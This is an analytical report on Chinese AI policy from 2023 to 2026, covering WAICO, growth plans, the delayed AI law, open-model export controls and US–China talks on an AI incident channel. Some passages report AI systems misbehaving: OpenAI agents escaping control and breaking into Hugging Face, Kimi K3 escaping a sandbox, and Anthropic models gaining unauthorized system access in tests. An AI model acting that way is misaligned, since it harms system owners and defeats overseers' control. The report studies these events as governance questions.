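Those who see WAICO as a bid for influence expect that influence to spread mainly through habits and contacts. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body. Bringing officials together, training them and setting standards can make China's approach seem normal, including the idea that each state may control information as it likes. Basu adds that influence could also spread through the technology itself, because a Chinese model may remain censored wherever a foreign government installs it.

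Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Chinese rules and standards will also help China commercially, by making it easier for Chinese companies to sell models abroad and raising costs for American companies. WAICO's role in matching buyers and suppliers fits this argument well, as does its membership, since few signatories other than China have strong AI industries to protect.

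The other view starts with what the United States stopped doing. Basu describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and American withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes rights on the internet, and from a forum that helps countries build cyber skills. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, a White House adviser said that Washington wanted the world to use American chips and models "from the bottom up". This treated other countries as customers, whereas China offered their governments training, cheap models and a vote. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks that rapidly changing American rules on foreign access to AI models have also made China look like the steadier partner.

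These accounts are compatible, and the second helps explain why the first might succeed. But the American retreat is only part of the explanation. China launched its 2023 initiative and its UN resolution while Joe Biden was president and the United States was active in AI diplomacy, and Trump's policies later made it easier for China to win support for this existing project.

How much influence China has gained is less certain. Basu's judgment in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions is out of date now that there are thirty-seven signatures. He also made the broader point that these governments take help from several powers without adopting any one model. That has held up better, and Kenya is a good example. Blablová suspects that WAICO so far mostly groups together projects China was already running with individual countries.

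For AI safety, the most important gap is that no international body can test advanced models or limit their release, and WAICO does not fill it. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could make the world's AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Its members would have some leverage, since many are likely to be large users of Chinese models and could ask for test results before adopting one. China's first pledges to them cover courses, application centers and weather forecasts, but not testing.

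## Growth policy, open models and the delayed AI law, 2023 to 2026

China offers WAICO's members help with using AI but little help with testing it, and its domestic policy has the same priorities. Since 2023 the government has set targets for AI adoption, financed domestic chips and put off a general AI law. This is the strongest evidence that rivalry pushed China toward competitiveness, because decisions about money, deadlines and legal powers show a government's priorities better than speeches do.

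### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download its weights. Chinese officials saw a domestic company come close to the American frontier despite the chip controls. R1 did less to show that China could manage without American chips, because DeepSeek had trained it on processors that Nvidia made for the Chinese market before Washington banned those too.

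Leaders soon embraced the company in public. In February, Xi met the heads of private businesses in Beijing. The guests included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Jack Ma of Alibaba, who had largely withdrawn from public life after regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant in 2020. In April the legislature passed a law to promote the private economy. Officials had drafted it before R1 came out, and weak economic growth had already given them reason to reconcile with technology companies. DeepSeek's success probably sped up the reconciliation and made AI developers its main beneficiaries.

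Official favor also brought a new kind of supervision. Regulators, who before 2022 had worried that technology companies were too powerful at home, now also worried about losing them to foreigners. In April 2026 the economic planning ministry, the NDRC, ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Authorities also investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

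The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of policy in the DeepSeek era found that Beijing had tended to tighten its AI rules when it felt technologically strong and loosen them when it felt behind. By that pattern, R1 should have led to stricter regulation, but the economy was still weak and officials wanted AI to help revive it.

### Targets for AI Plus

In August 2025, the State Council set out the AI Plus Initiative, which aims to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China aims to have become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

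These targets are vague because the State Council did not define adoption. A local official could perhaps report success by counting phones with built-in assistants that nobody uses. Even so, provinces and ministries can compete to meet a numerical target with a deadline. The document also has a passage on safety, which covers opaque models, false output and discrimination and repeats Xi's formula on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It sets no numerical safety targets, such as a share of advanced models that outside experts should test by 2027.

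### The Five-Year Plan and domestic chips

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, guides budgets and officials' priorities until 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (Concordia AI, 2026) examines all 30 of the plan's references to AI. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of research, whereas the new one focuses on its use. It calls for first building up domestic chips, computing centers, software and data, and then using AI to raise productivity across industry.

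The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Concordia believes this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since 2023. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. The plan sets no date for AGI and calls for developing industry-specific models alongside general ones. China is therefore competing hard, but its leaders have not committed everything to reaching human-level AI first.

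The safety passages are more detailed than those in the previous plan. They call for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk over the full life cycle of AI. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) adds that the drafters want clearer rights and duties for developers, operators and users. But the only specific dangers Concordia found in them were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The plan covers jobs much more fully, proposing to track AI's effect on employment and retrain workers.

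Ministers repeated both messages that month. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety and that AI must remain under people's control. For the first time, the premier's annual work report also called for improving AI governance. China's growth documents now routinely mentioned safety, but officials did not give figures for it as they did for output and adoption.

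DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this was the first five-year plan since the American-led chip controls began. China's ambitions in high technology are decades older, but the controls made its existing wish for self-reliance far more urgent. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for China that Washington had just allowed back on sale. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Whether or not the worry was sincere, a regulator responsible for *anquan* was helping domestic chipmakers. It was also limiting the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, so Beijing was willing to slow them somewhat for the sake of independence.

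### Money for growth and money for safety

The third phase of China's national chip fund started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in registered capital. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). In March 2025 the NDRC announced a state venture fund for AI and other technologies, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. These sums do not include companies' own spending.

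No comparable public total exists for safety spending. CnAISDA has no known budget, and its members have no common accounts that separate safety work from their other research, so a low published figure would miss real spending. The CAC and provincial offices also employ people to review chatbots, but most of that work concerns content, and counting all these censors as safety staff would overstate the total.

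The British institute's budget of £50 million a year equals less than 1 percent of the capital in China's AI fund. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the fund's capital is meant to last for years and earn a return. But China could clearly afford a testing body as large as Britain's without noticeably slowing its industrial program. Officials' priorities, or rivalry among the institutions that wanted the role, explain the lack of one better than a shortage of money does.

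### The law that kept moving

A comprehensive AI law could give the CAC powers that ministry rules cannot, such as ordering tests of models that companies use only internally. The table shows how the proposal fared in the annual plans of the State Council, which drafts many bills, and the legislature, which passes them.

| Year | State Council's plan | Legislature's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare a draft AI law for submission | No AI law listed for review that year |
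| 2024 | Prepare a draft AI law for submission | AI legislation listed |
| 2025 | Only "promote the legislative work for AI development" | AI legislation still listed, as a preliminary project |
| 2026 | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI | AI legislation listed again |

In 2025 the named draft law disappeared from the State Council's plan, but the subject stayed on the legislature's agenda as a preliminary project. BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* gives the legislature's wording for that year. Legislators may take up a preliminary project when it is ready, so the listing did not commit them to a date. Accounts that say China abandoned the law in 2025 overstate the change, since the law lost priority and for a time was not listed by name.

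Officials seldom explained the delay directly. In March 2026, Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). He was more definite about laws on finance and transnational corruption, which he expected that year. The justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research. These promises imply that officials did not think they knew enough to write the law.

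People outside government gave fuller reasons for the delay. In *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, Zhang reported that industry insiders had told the *South China Morning Post* that China had enough practical experience by 2026 to regulate more broadly. If so, it had made sense to wait. Officials also had alternatives. They could add an AI article to an existing statute, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law, or write a narrow rule for a new product such as AI companions. Both are easier to correct than a general law if the technology changes. In September 2025, Geopolitechs wrote that the government had become much more cautious about AI governance, while scholars continued to argue intensely but with little apparent influence on policy.

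The rivalry with the United States is another possible explanation for the delay. A broad law might have burdened developers just as DeepSeek gave officials hope of catching up, and the State Council weakened its wording within months of R1's release. The timing suggests a link, but the plan included no reasons, and the need for more experience could also explain the delay.

It is also unclear how much the delay reduced safety, because many supporters of the law wanted it to promote AI. Chinese scholars circulated a draft, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). Its first article puts technological innovation and a healthy AI industry ahead of regulating products and safeguarding national security. The delegates who proposed a law in 2025 also presented it as a way to make China a global AI power. An early law might have given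 developers legal certainty and access to data without requiring any tests for dangerous abilities.

The State Council's 2026 plan covers a similar mix, including data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains. Zhang called the plan China's first confirmation that it was drafting a "comprehensive law". Earlier plans had already named a draft AI law, so the broader description is the new part. "Comprehensive legislation" could also mean several related acts.

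By autumn, officials' plans had become more ambitious again. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reported that they had recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. Taken literally, such a law would apply from training to withdrawal from use and could close the gap left by the research exemption in the 2023 chatbot measures. But the same phrase appears in the Five-Year Plan with few details. The law will improve safety only if its drafters give some agency the power to inspect powerful models before release and decide what happens when one fails.

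### Why China gives its models away

Chinese companies began publishing powerful models before leaders made openness a national policy. They usually release the weights but keep the training data private. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many people use "open source" only when developers also share their data and training code, which few do. Chinese officials generally call both kinds of release "open source".

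Releasing models openly suited companies that were behind and short of chips. Outside programmers find faults, adapt a model to new hardware and build products on it at their own expense. Users can run it on their own computers, so the developer needs fewer chips to serve them. Foreign customers who would not send data to a company in China may still download its model. The attention R1 received as an open model also made supporting openness an easy choice for the government.

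Open models also fit AI Plus because a hospital in a poor province, for example, can adapt a free model to its records without buying access from a technology company. In the 2026 work report, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese models were leading the global open-source ecosystem and promised support for its developers. In July, Xi Jinping called on all countries to encourage open source (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

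Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a strategic aim in this. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she calls the popularity of China's open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Users who download a model depend on China less than she implies, because they keep their copy whatever Beijing does, but they would still rely on Chinese developers for newer versions.

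Developers cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so open release becomes riskier as models become more capable. In July 2026, RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* judged GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), almost as good at finding software flaws as Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. If that comparison is even roughly right, open release of similar Chinese models would give criminals much of the ability Anthropic was trying to keep from them. It would also give defenders a cheap tool for finding the same flaws first, though many organizations take months to fix known flaws.

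Commercial pressure may weaken the open-model policy before safety concerns do. Schaefer notes that training frontier models is expensive and that companies can earn more from closed models. Alibaba has already kept its most powerful model closed, according to Thorbecke.

### Possible limits on exports

In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive frontier models, a ban on public release or at least a restriction to domestic use. Scholars' proposals do not necessarily reflect official policy, but publication in a court journal gives these some respectability.

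Over the following weeks the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to The Straits Times, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, both open and closed, and making theft of AI technology an offense under the national security law. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports a second account of the talks, in which the ministry considered barring foreigners from downloading model weights while still letting them use the models as online services. Companies objected, and some warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

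On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that met many of the companies' concerns. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export bans and restrictions. The table combines details from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

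| Proposed treatment | What it covers in AI |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Export restriction | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; some chip designs |
| Simplified licensing | Open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centers abroad |
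| No control | Use through websites, apps and APIs; technology already in the public domain |

Suppose Moonshot builds a model with 3 trillion parameters. Foreigners could use it through Moonshot's website without an export license. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot would probably have to go through the ministry, perhaps by the simplified route. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer apply. The government would have one chance to intervene, just before release, which is also the last moment when a safety test can do much good.

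The system was already partly operating in October, because the ministry required exporters to register some transfers at once while public comment on the draft ran until November 15. On October 22 an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registering models is much milder than withholding them, and these registrations suggest that Beijing did not intend to end open release.

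Officials gave safety as one of their reasons. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, also read the summer's discussions as a sign of growing concern in Beijing about the cyber abilities of Chinese models (FDD 2026).

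The draft's design fits a fear of losing valuable technology better than it fits a concern about dangerous models. One test is parameter count, but a smaller model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a larger one that writes advertisements. The alternative test, world-leading ability, covers the models competitors would most want. Export controls also don't stop someone inside China from misusing a model. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the list would help keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

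The exemption for online services is compatible with either motive. Hosting a model is safer than releasing it openly because the developer can watch for abuse and block users. Hosting also prevents foreigners from obtaining the weights while the developer still earns money from customers.

### Development first, with some rules kept

Leaders put "development first," but they clearly did not deregulate in general or give up every kind of safety for speed. They kept the CAC's filing system for chatbots, even though it can delay the launch of a new model, and after R1 appeared they added labeling duties, rules on AI companions and heavier fines.

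Some of these rules mainly protect the Party. But the rules on AI companions suggest that officials were also willing to burden companies to protect ordinary people, when the harm was familiar and preventing it did not threaten China's position in the AI race with the United States.

For the dangers of frontier models, by contrast, the government relied on voluntary guidance and pledges while it financed faster development and praised open release. Rivalry is one explanation, since a binding release threshold could hold back the models that compete with American ones. But officials may have thought that Chinese models were too weak to need such a threshold, or found content easier to define and test than these dangers. These reasons became less convincing as the models improved.

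## Stronger American models, Xi's Shanghai speech and talks with Washington in 2026

The Chinese commerce ministry justified its October 2026 export controls partly by citing AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. American companies had made that danger much more immediate since the spring, with models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the same months, Chinese leaders called more often for human control of AI, Chinese state media attacked American proposals to slow AI down, and the two governments resumed talks on AI.

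### Mythos and the Beijing summit, April and May

In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own software, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general use. Chinese institutions were not among them. The restriction still benefits China by keeping a powerful tool away from criminals, and when a company with access repairs a widely used operating system, a Chinese bank that installs the update is safer too. But organizations with access have little reason to check software that only Chinese companies use, and Chinese officials could not rule out that American intelligence agencies would use the same hacking abilities against them.

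The most powerful models were on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing a month later. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping such models from "non-state bad actors". That focus suited both governments because neither had to discuss its own hacking.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the American side in the AI talks, told CNBC that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The American lead may be part of the reason, since a country facing a rival's stronger models has more reason to want limits on them. It cannot be the whole reason, because Xi had called for human control of AI in 2023 and warned the Politburo about loss of control of technology in January 2026, three months before Mythos.

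### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 17

Xi announced the founding of WAICO in his speech opening the World AI Conference on July 17. Near the beginning he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". His answer on safety is the second of four points, after one on innovation and open source, and is about 100 words long in the official English text.

Xi first told governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He did not define the terms, but they resemble the inherent and derivative risks in TC260's Framework, especially as translated in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, "intrinsic and derivative". In the next sentence he mentioned abuse and malicious use, which fall under the Framework's remaining class, application risks. His speechwriters probably knew the Framework, so a technical committee's classification of risks had apparently reached the general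 secretary's speeches within a year.

He then called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Most of this repeats his formula of April 2025. The phrase about human control comes from his 2023 initiative, which placed the duty on developers. In Shanghai he asked this of governments, which is a somewhat larger demand because they can pass laws and inspect companies. He did not propose a test, a threshold or a body to check compliance.

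The words "loss of control" do not appear in the English text of the speech. The Chinese sentence that introduces the passage, as quoted in the *People's Daily* essay *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), is 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, or "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability". It also refers to the goal, 可控 (controllable), rather than the danger, 失控 (out of control). Arcesati's description of the speech as Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI therefore depends, at least in English, on Xi's demand for human control. This reading is fair, because a leader has little reason to demand a safeguard against something he thinks impossible, but the warning is less direct than the one Xi gave the Politburo in January.

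In Party texts, "controllable" can also mean sovereign control over technology. The phrase "always under human control" is harder to read that way, so it is better evidence that Xi was referring to how AI systems behave.

In about a quarter of the passage on safety, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but American chip controls and blacklists of Chinese institutions are the obvious targets. Because he made this complaint as part of his point on safety, a government that endorsed the whole passage would also be criticizing Washington.

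China is open to the same criticism. Two months later, its security minister published a list of AI threats that included political rumors, and its commerce ministry then proposed its own restrictions on exporting AI models. Any country that bans exports of important AI technology pursues its own security at others' expense, so the criticism would apply to China even if Beijing said it objected only to policies of that kind.

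Later in the speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Ding Xuexiang had made a similar point at Davos with his comparison to a car's brakes. Neither man said what developers should do when they can solve a safety problem only by slowing down. By December 1, *People's Daily* was telling domestic readers that safety and controllability were an increasingly important precondition for high-quality growth. This goes a little further than Xi's image, because a precondition has to come first.

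### Chen Yixin on American models, September 13

The minister who wrote the list of threats was Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency. His article appeared on September 13 in *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信), a government magazine on internet policy. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprints the opening, in which Chen called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry between major powers. He then described six risks, which appear in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

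- *Political security.* Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and stir up conflict. Chen noted that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.
- *Cyberattacks.* New models make it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and exploit them.
- *Espionage.* Foreign agencies use AI to gather Chinese data, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products. Open-source agents such as the popular "Lobster" can leak data or let outsiders take over a device.
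- *Technological monopoly.* Certain countries restrict other countries' access to technology in the name of national security.
- *Social order.* Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible for harm, and the law has not kept up.
- *War.* AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one, as in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

Chen was most specific about cyberattacks. He wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new stage, in which AI is used for both attack and defense. He said some countries and organizations can now find flaws in bulk, automatically link them into a route through a network, and complete complex hacking tasks. He saw this as a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, a legal category that includes systems for energy, transport and finance. Linked flaws can take an attacker from an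 employee's email account to the controls of a power station, even though each minor flaw may be of little use alone. Skilled people used to need weeks for such work, which limited how many targets they could attack.

Chen did not mention Chinese models in this passage, although criminals and defenders alike can freely download Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the model that RANE had compared to Mythos. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped their developer's control broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Strict safeguards can therefore hinder defenders, but this example does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

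None of Chen's six risks is loss of control. The fifth comes closest, but it concerns unclear responsibility for automated decisions, not AI that resists correction. Most of the dangers he listed come from people, usually foreigners, who use AI against China. A counterintelligence minister would be expected to focus on such threats, which limits what his article can prove, but it is good evidence that stronger American models had alarmed China's security officials. The remedies for that alarm are better defenses and more Chinese technology. If anything, it gives Chinese developers a reason to speed up work on their own models rather than hold them back.

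### Calls for a slowdown, and Beijing's reply

The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Amodei also proposed measures against China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 references to China in the essay and quoted his hope that the measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Amodei conceded that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require China's cooperation.

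Global Times, a state-backed newspaper known for its nationalist tone, attacked the essay for most of the following week. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) concluded that the companies calling for a slowdown wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), also in Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei and American politicians who opposed any pause, because both wanted to keep the United States ahead.

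The foreign ministry took the same side in more restrained terms. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. His statement was the official position, whereas Global Times often goes further than the government.

The Chinese complaint about motives has some basis. Amodei tied the slowdown to America's lead, and a Chinese official could hardly accept a safety plan meant to leave China further behind. But a self-interested argument can still be correct about the danger, and the Chinese coverage partly acknowledged this. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), published in the Global Times, described four cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations'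 real systems during tests. It also mentioned OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. A Fudan University scholar quoted in the article criticized Washington for letting competition with China push safety aside.

Global Times even used loss of control as an argument against Amodei. According to Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026), its commentary warned that excluding China from AI innovation would noticeably increase that risk. The quoted passage gives little reasoning for this, but a better argument is that researchers who cannot exchange results on dangerous behavior will have to discover the same failures separately.

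Chinese officials were also urging caution. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on AI legislation. In September, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI carefully to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. That month TC260 also published the third edition of its Framework, which includes passages on deception and shutdown. TC260's views on the technical dangers were much closer to Anthropic's than the newspaper quarrel suggested.

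They differed on the remedy. Beijing wanted laws, standards and UN discussions, and none of these statements proposed that Chinese and American developers slow down together. China had not suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic had proposed, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Trump also rejected a slowdown, describing AI's critics as "very negative forces" and saying that whoever won the AI race "wins". By mid-September both governments had turned down the idea, and each could cite the other's determination to compete as a reason.

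### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials had first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

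The leaders achieved more in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their own accounts, which makes it the firmest thing the two countries have said together about AI. But it was only a political statement, and neither side agreed to let the other inspect its command systems. Neither had seemed about to let a computer make that decision.

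### The September talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed a regular AI dialogue, but did not formally set one up. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, training a new model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

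Twelve days later, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. The wording also shows that responsibility for the talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. These negotiators have direct access to both leaders and meet often, which makes it easier to keep a dialogue going. However, they are less suited to discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the AI dialogue could suffer whenever trade talks do.

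The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The controls were the dispute most likely to stop the talks, but they are also the American policy that most affects how fast China can develop AI.

In New York, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Beijing had not agreed by the next day, but it did during Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, when Xi also told Trump that AI should remain under human control, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi ugres US, China to keep AI* (2026).

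The table compares what each government reported after the three autumn meetings.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September 20 | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations | Dialogue established; alert system proposed for incidents that could threaten national security |
| Washington, September 23–25 | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November; a communication channel for "AI-related incidents" | An incident channel; agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
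| Shenzhen, November 19 | The countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI; "joint guardrails" needed |

The Chinese entry for Washington comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which is only a few sentences long. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the foreign ministry's one-page statement on the whole summit as light on details. The oddest difference between the Chinese and American accounts is the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence" in its reports on the September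 and November meetings. The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but the two governments may also describe an incident differently.

The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*. The incident channel therefore rests on the two governments' announcements, and either can let it lapse without breaking a treaty.

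### What would trigger an alert

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In September, Bessent spoke of threats to national security. In November, he said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

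Two events from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on the definition. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without a person directing them. Most people would call that serious, but it is not obvious that it threatened China's national security. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's sandbox. This did much less damage, but American officials might want to know what it revealed about the model. Neither case would require an alert on a narrow reading of Bessent's September wording, but under his broader November wording, the first probably would and the second might.

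A clearer case would be a swarm like the one in July getting into a Chinese port's network. OpenAI would first have to notice, and then tell the American government. An official there would have to decide the event was serious enough and call the right person in Beijing. That person would need the authority to warn the port and, above all, to tell the Chinese military that the intrusion was an accident. Without the call, Chinese officials could easily mistake American software inside a Chinese port for an American attack. The channel is most valuable when speed matters and the facts are unclear, as they would be here.

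Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for the alert system. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it does not require the two countries to trust each other, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. He thinks it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, which would help each side establish facts and intentions before either misjudged the other.

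There are reasons to doubt that officials would use it. An alert would reveal to a rival that a model has failed, and perhaps what the model can do. The government receiving the warning might also suspect that it was cover for deliberate hacking. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also left out companies. This is a serious gap because a developer will usually know about an escaped model before its government does.

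Open-weight models create a further problem that affects China more. Bessent's wording implies that a country knows how its models are being used, but Zhipu cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. If criminals in a third country used a copy to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know until the attack was reported in the news.

### Shenzhen, November 19

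In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Such an exchange would have been more useful than another statement of principle, since American and Chinese testers could have compared methods for catching a model that hides its abilities. It would also have carried a risk that both sides understood, because a good test for hacking ability can show a developer how to improve that ability.

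On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour on November 19, for the third time that year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and warm words from both.

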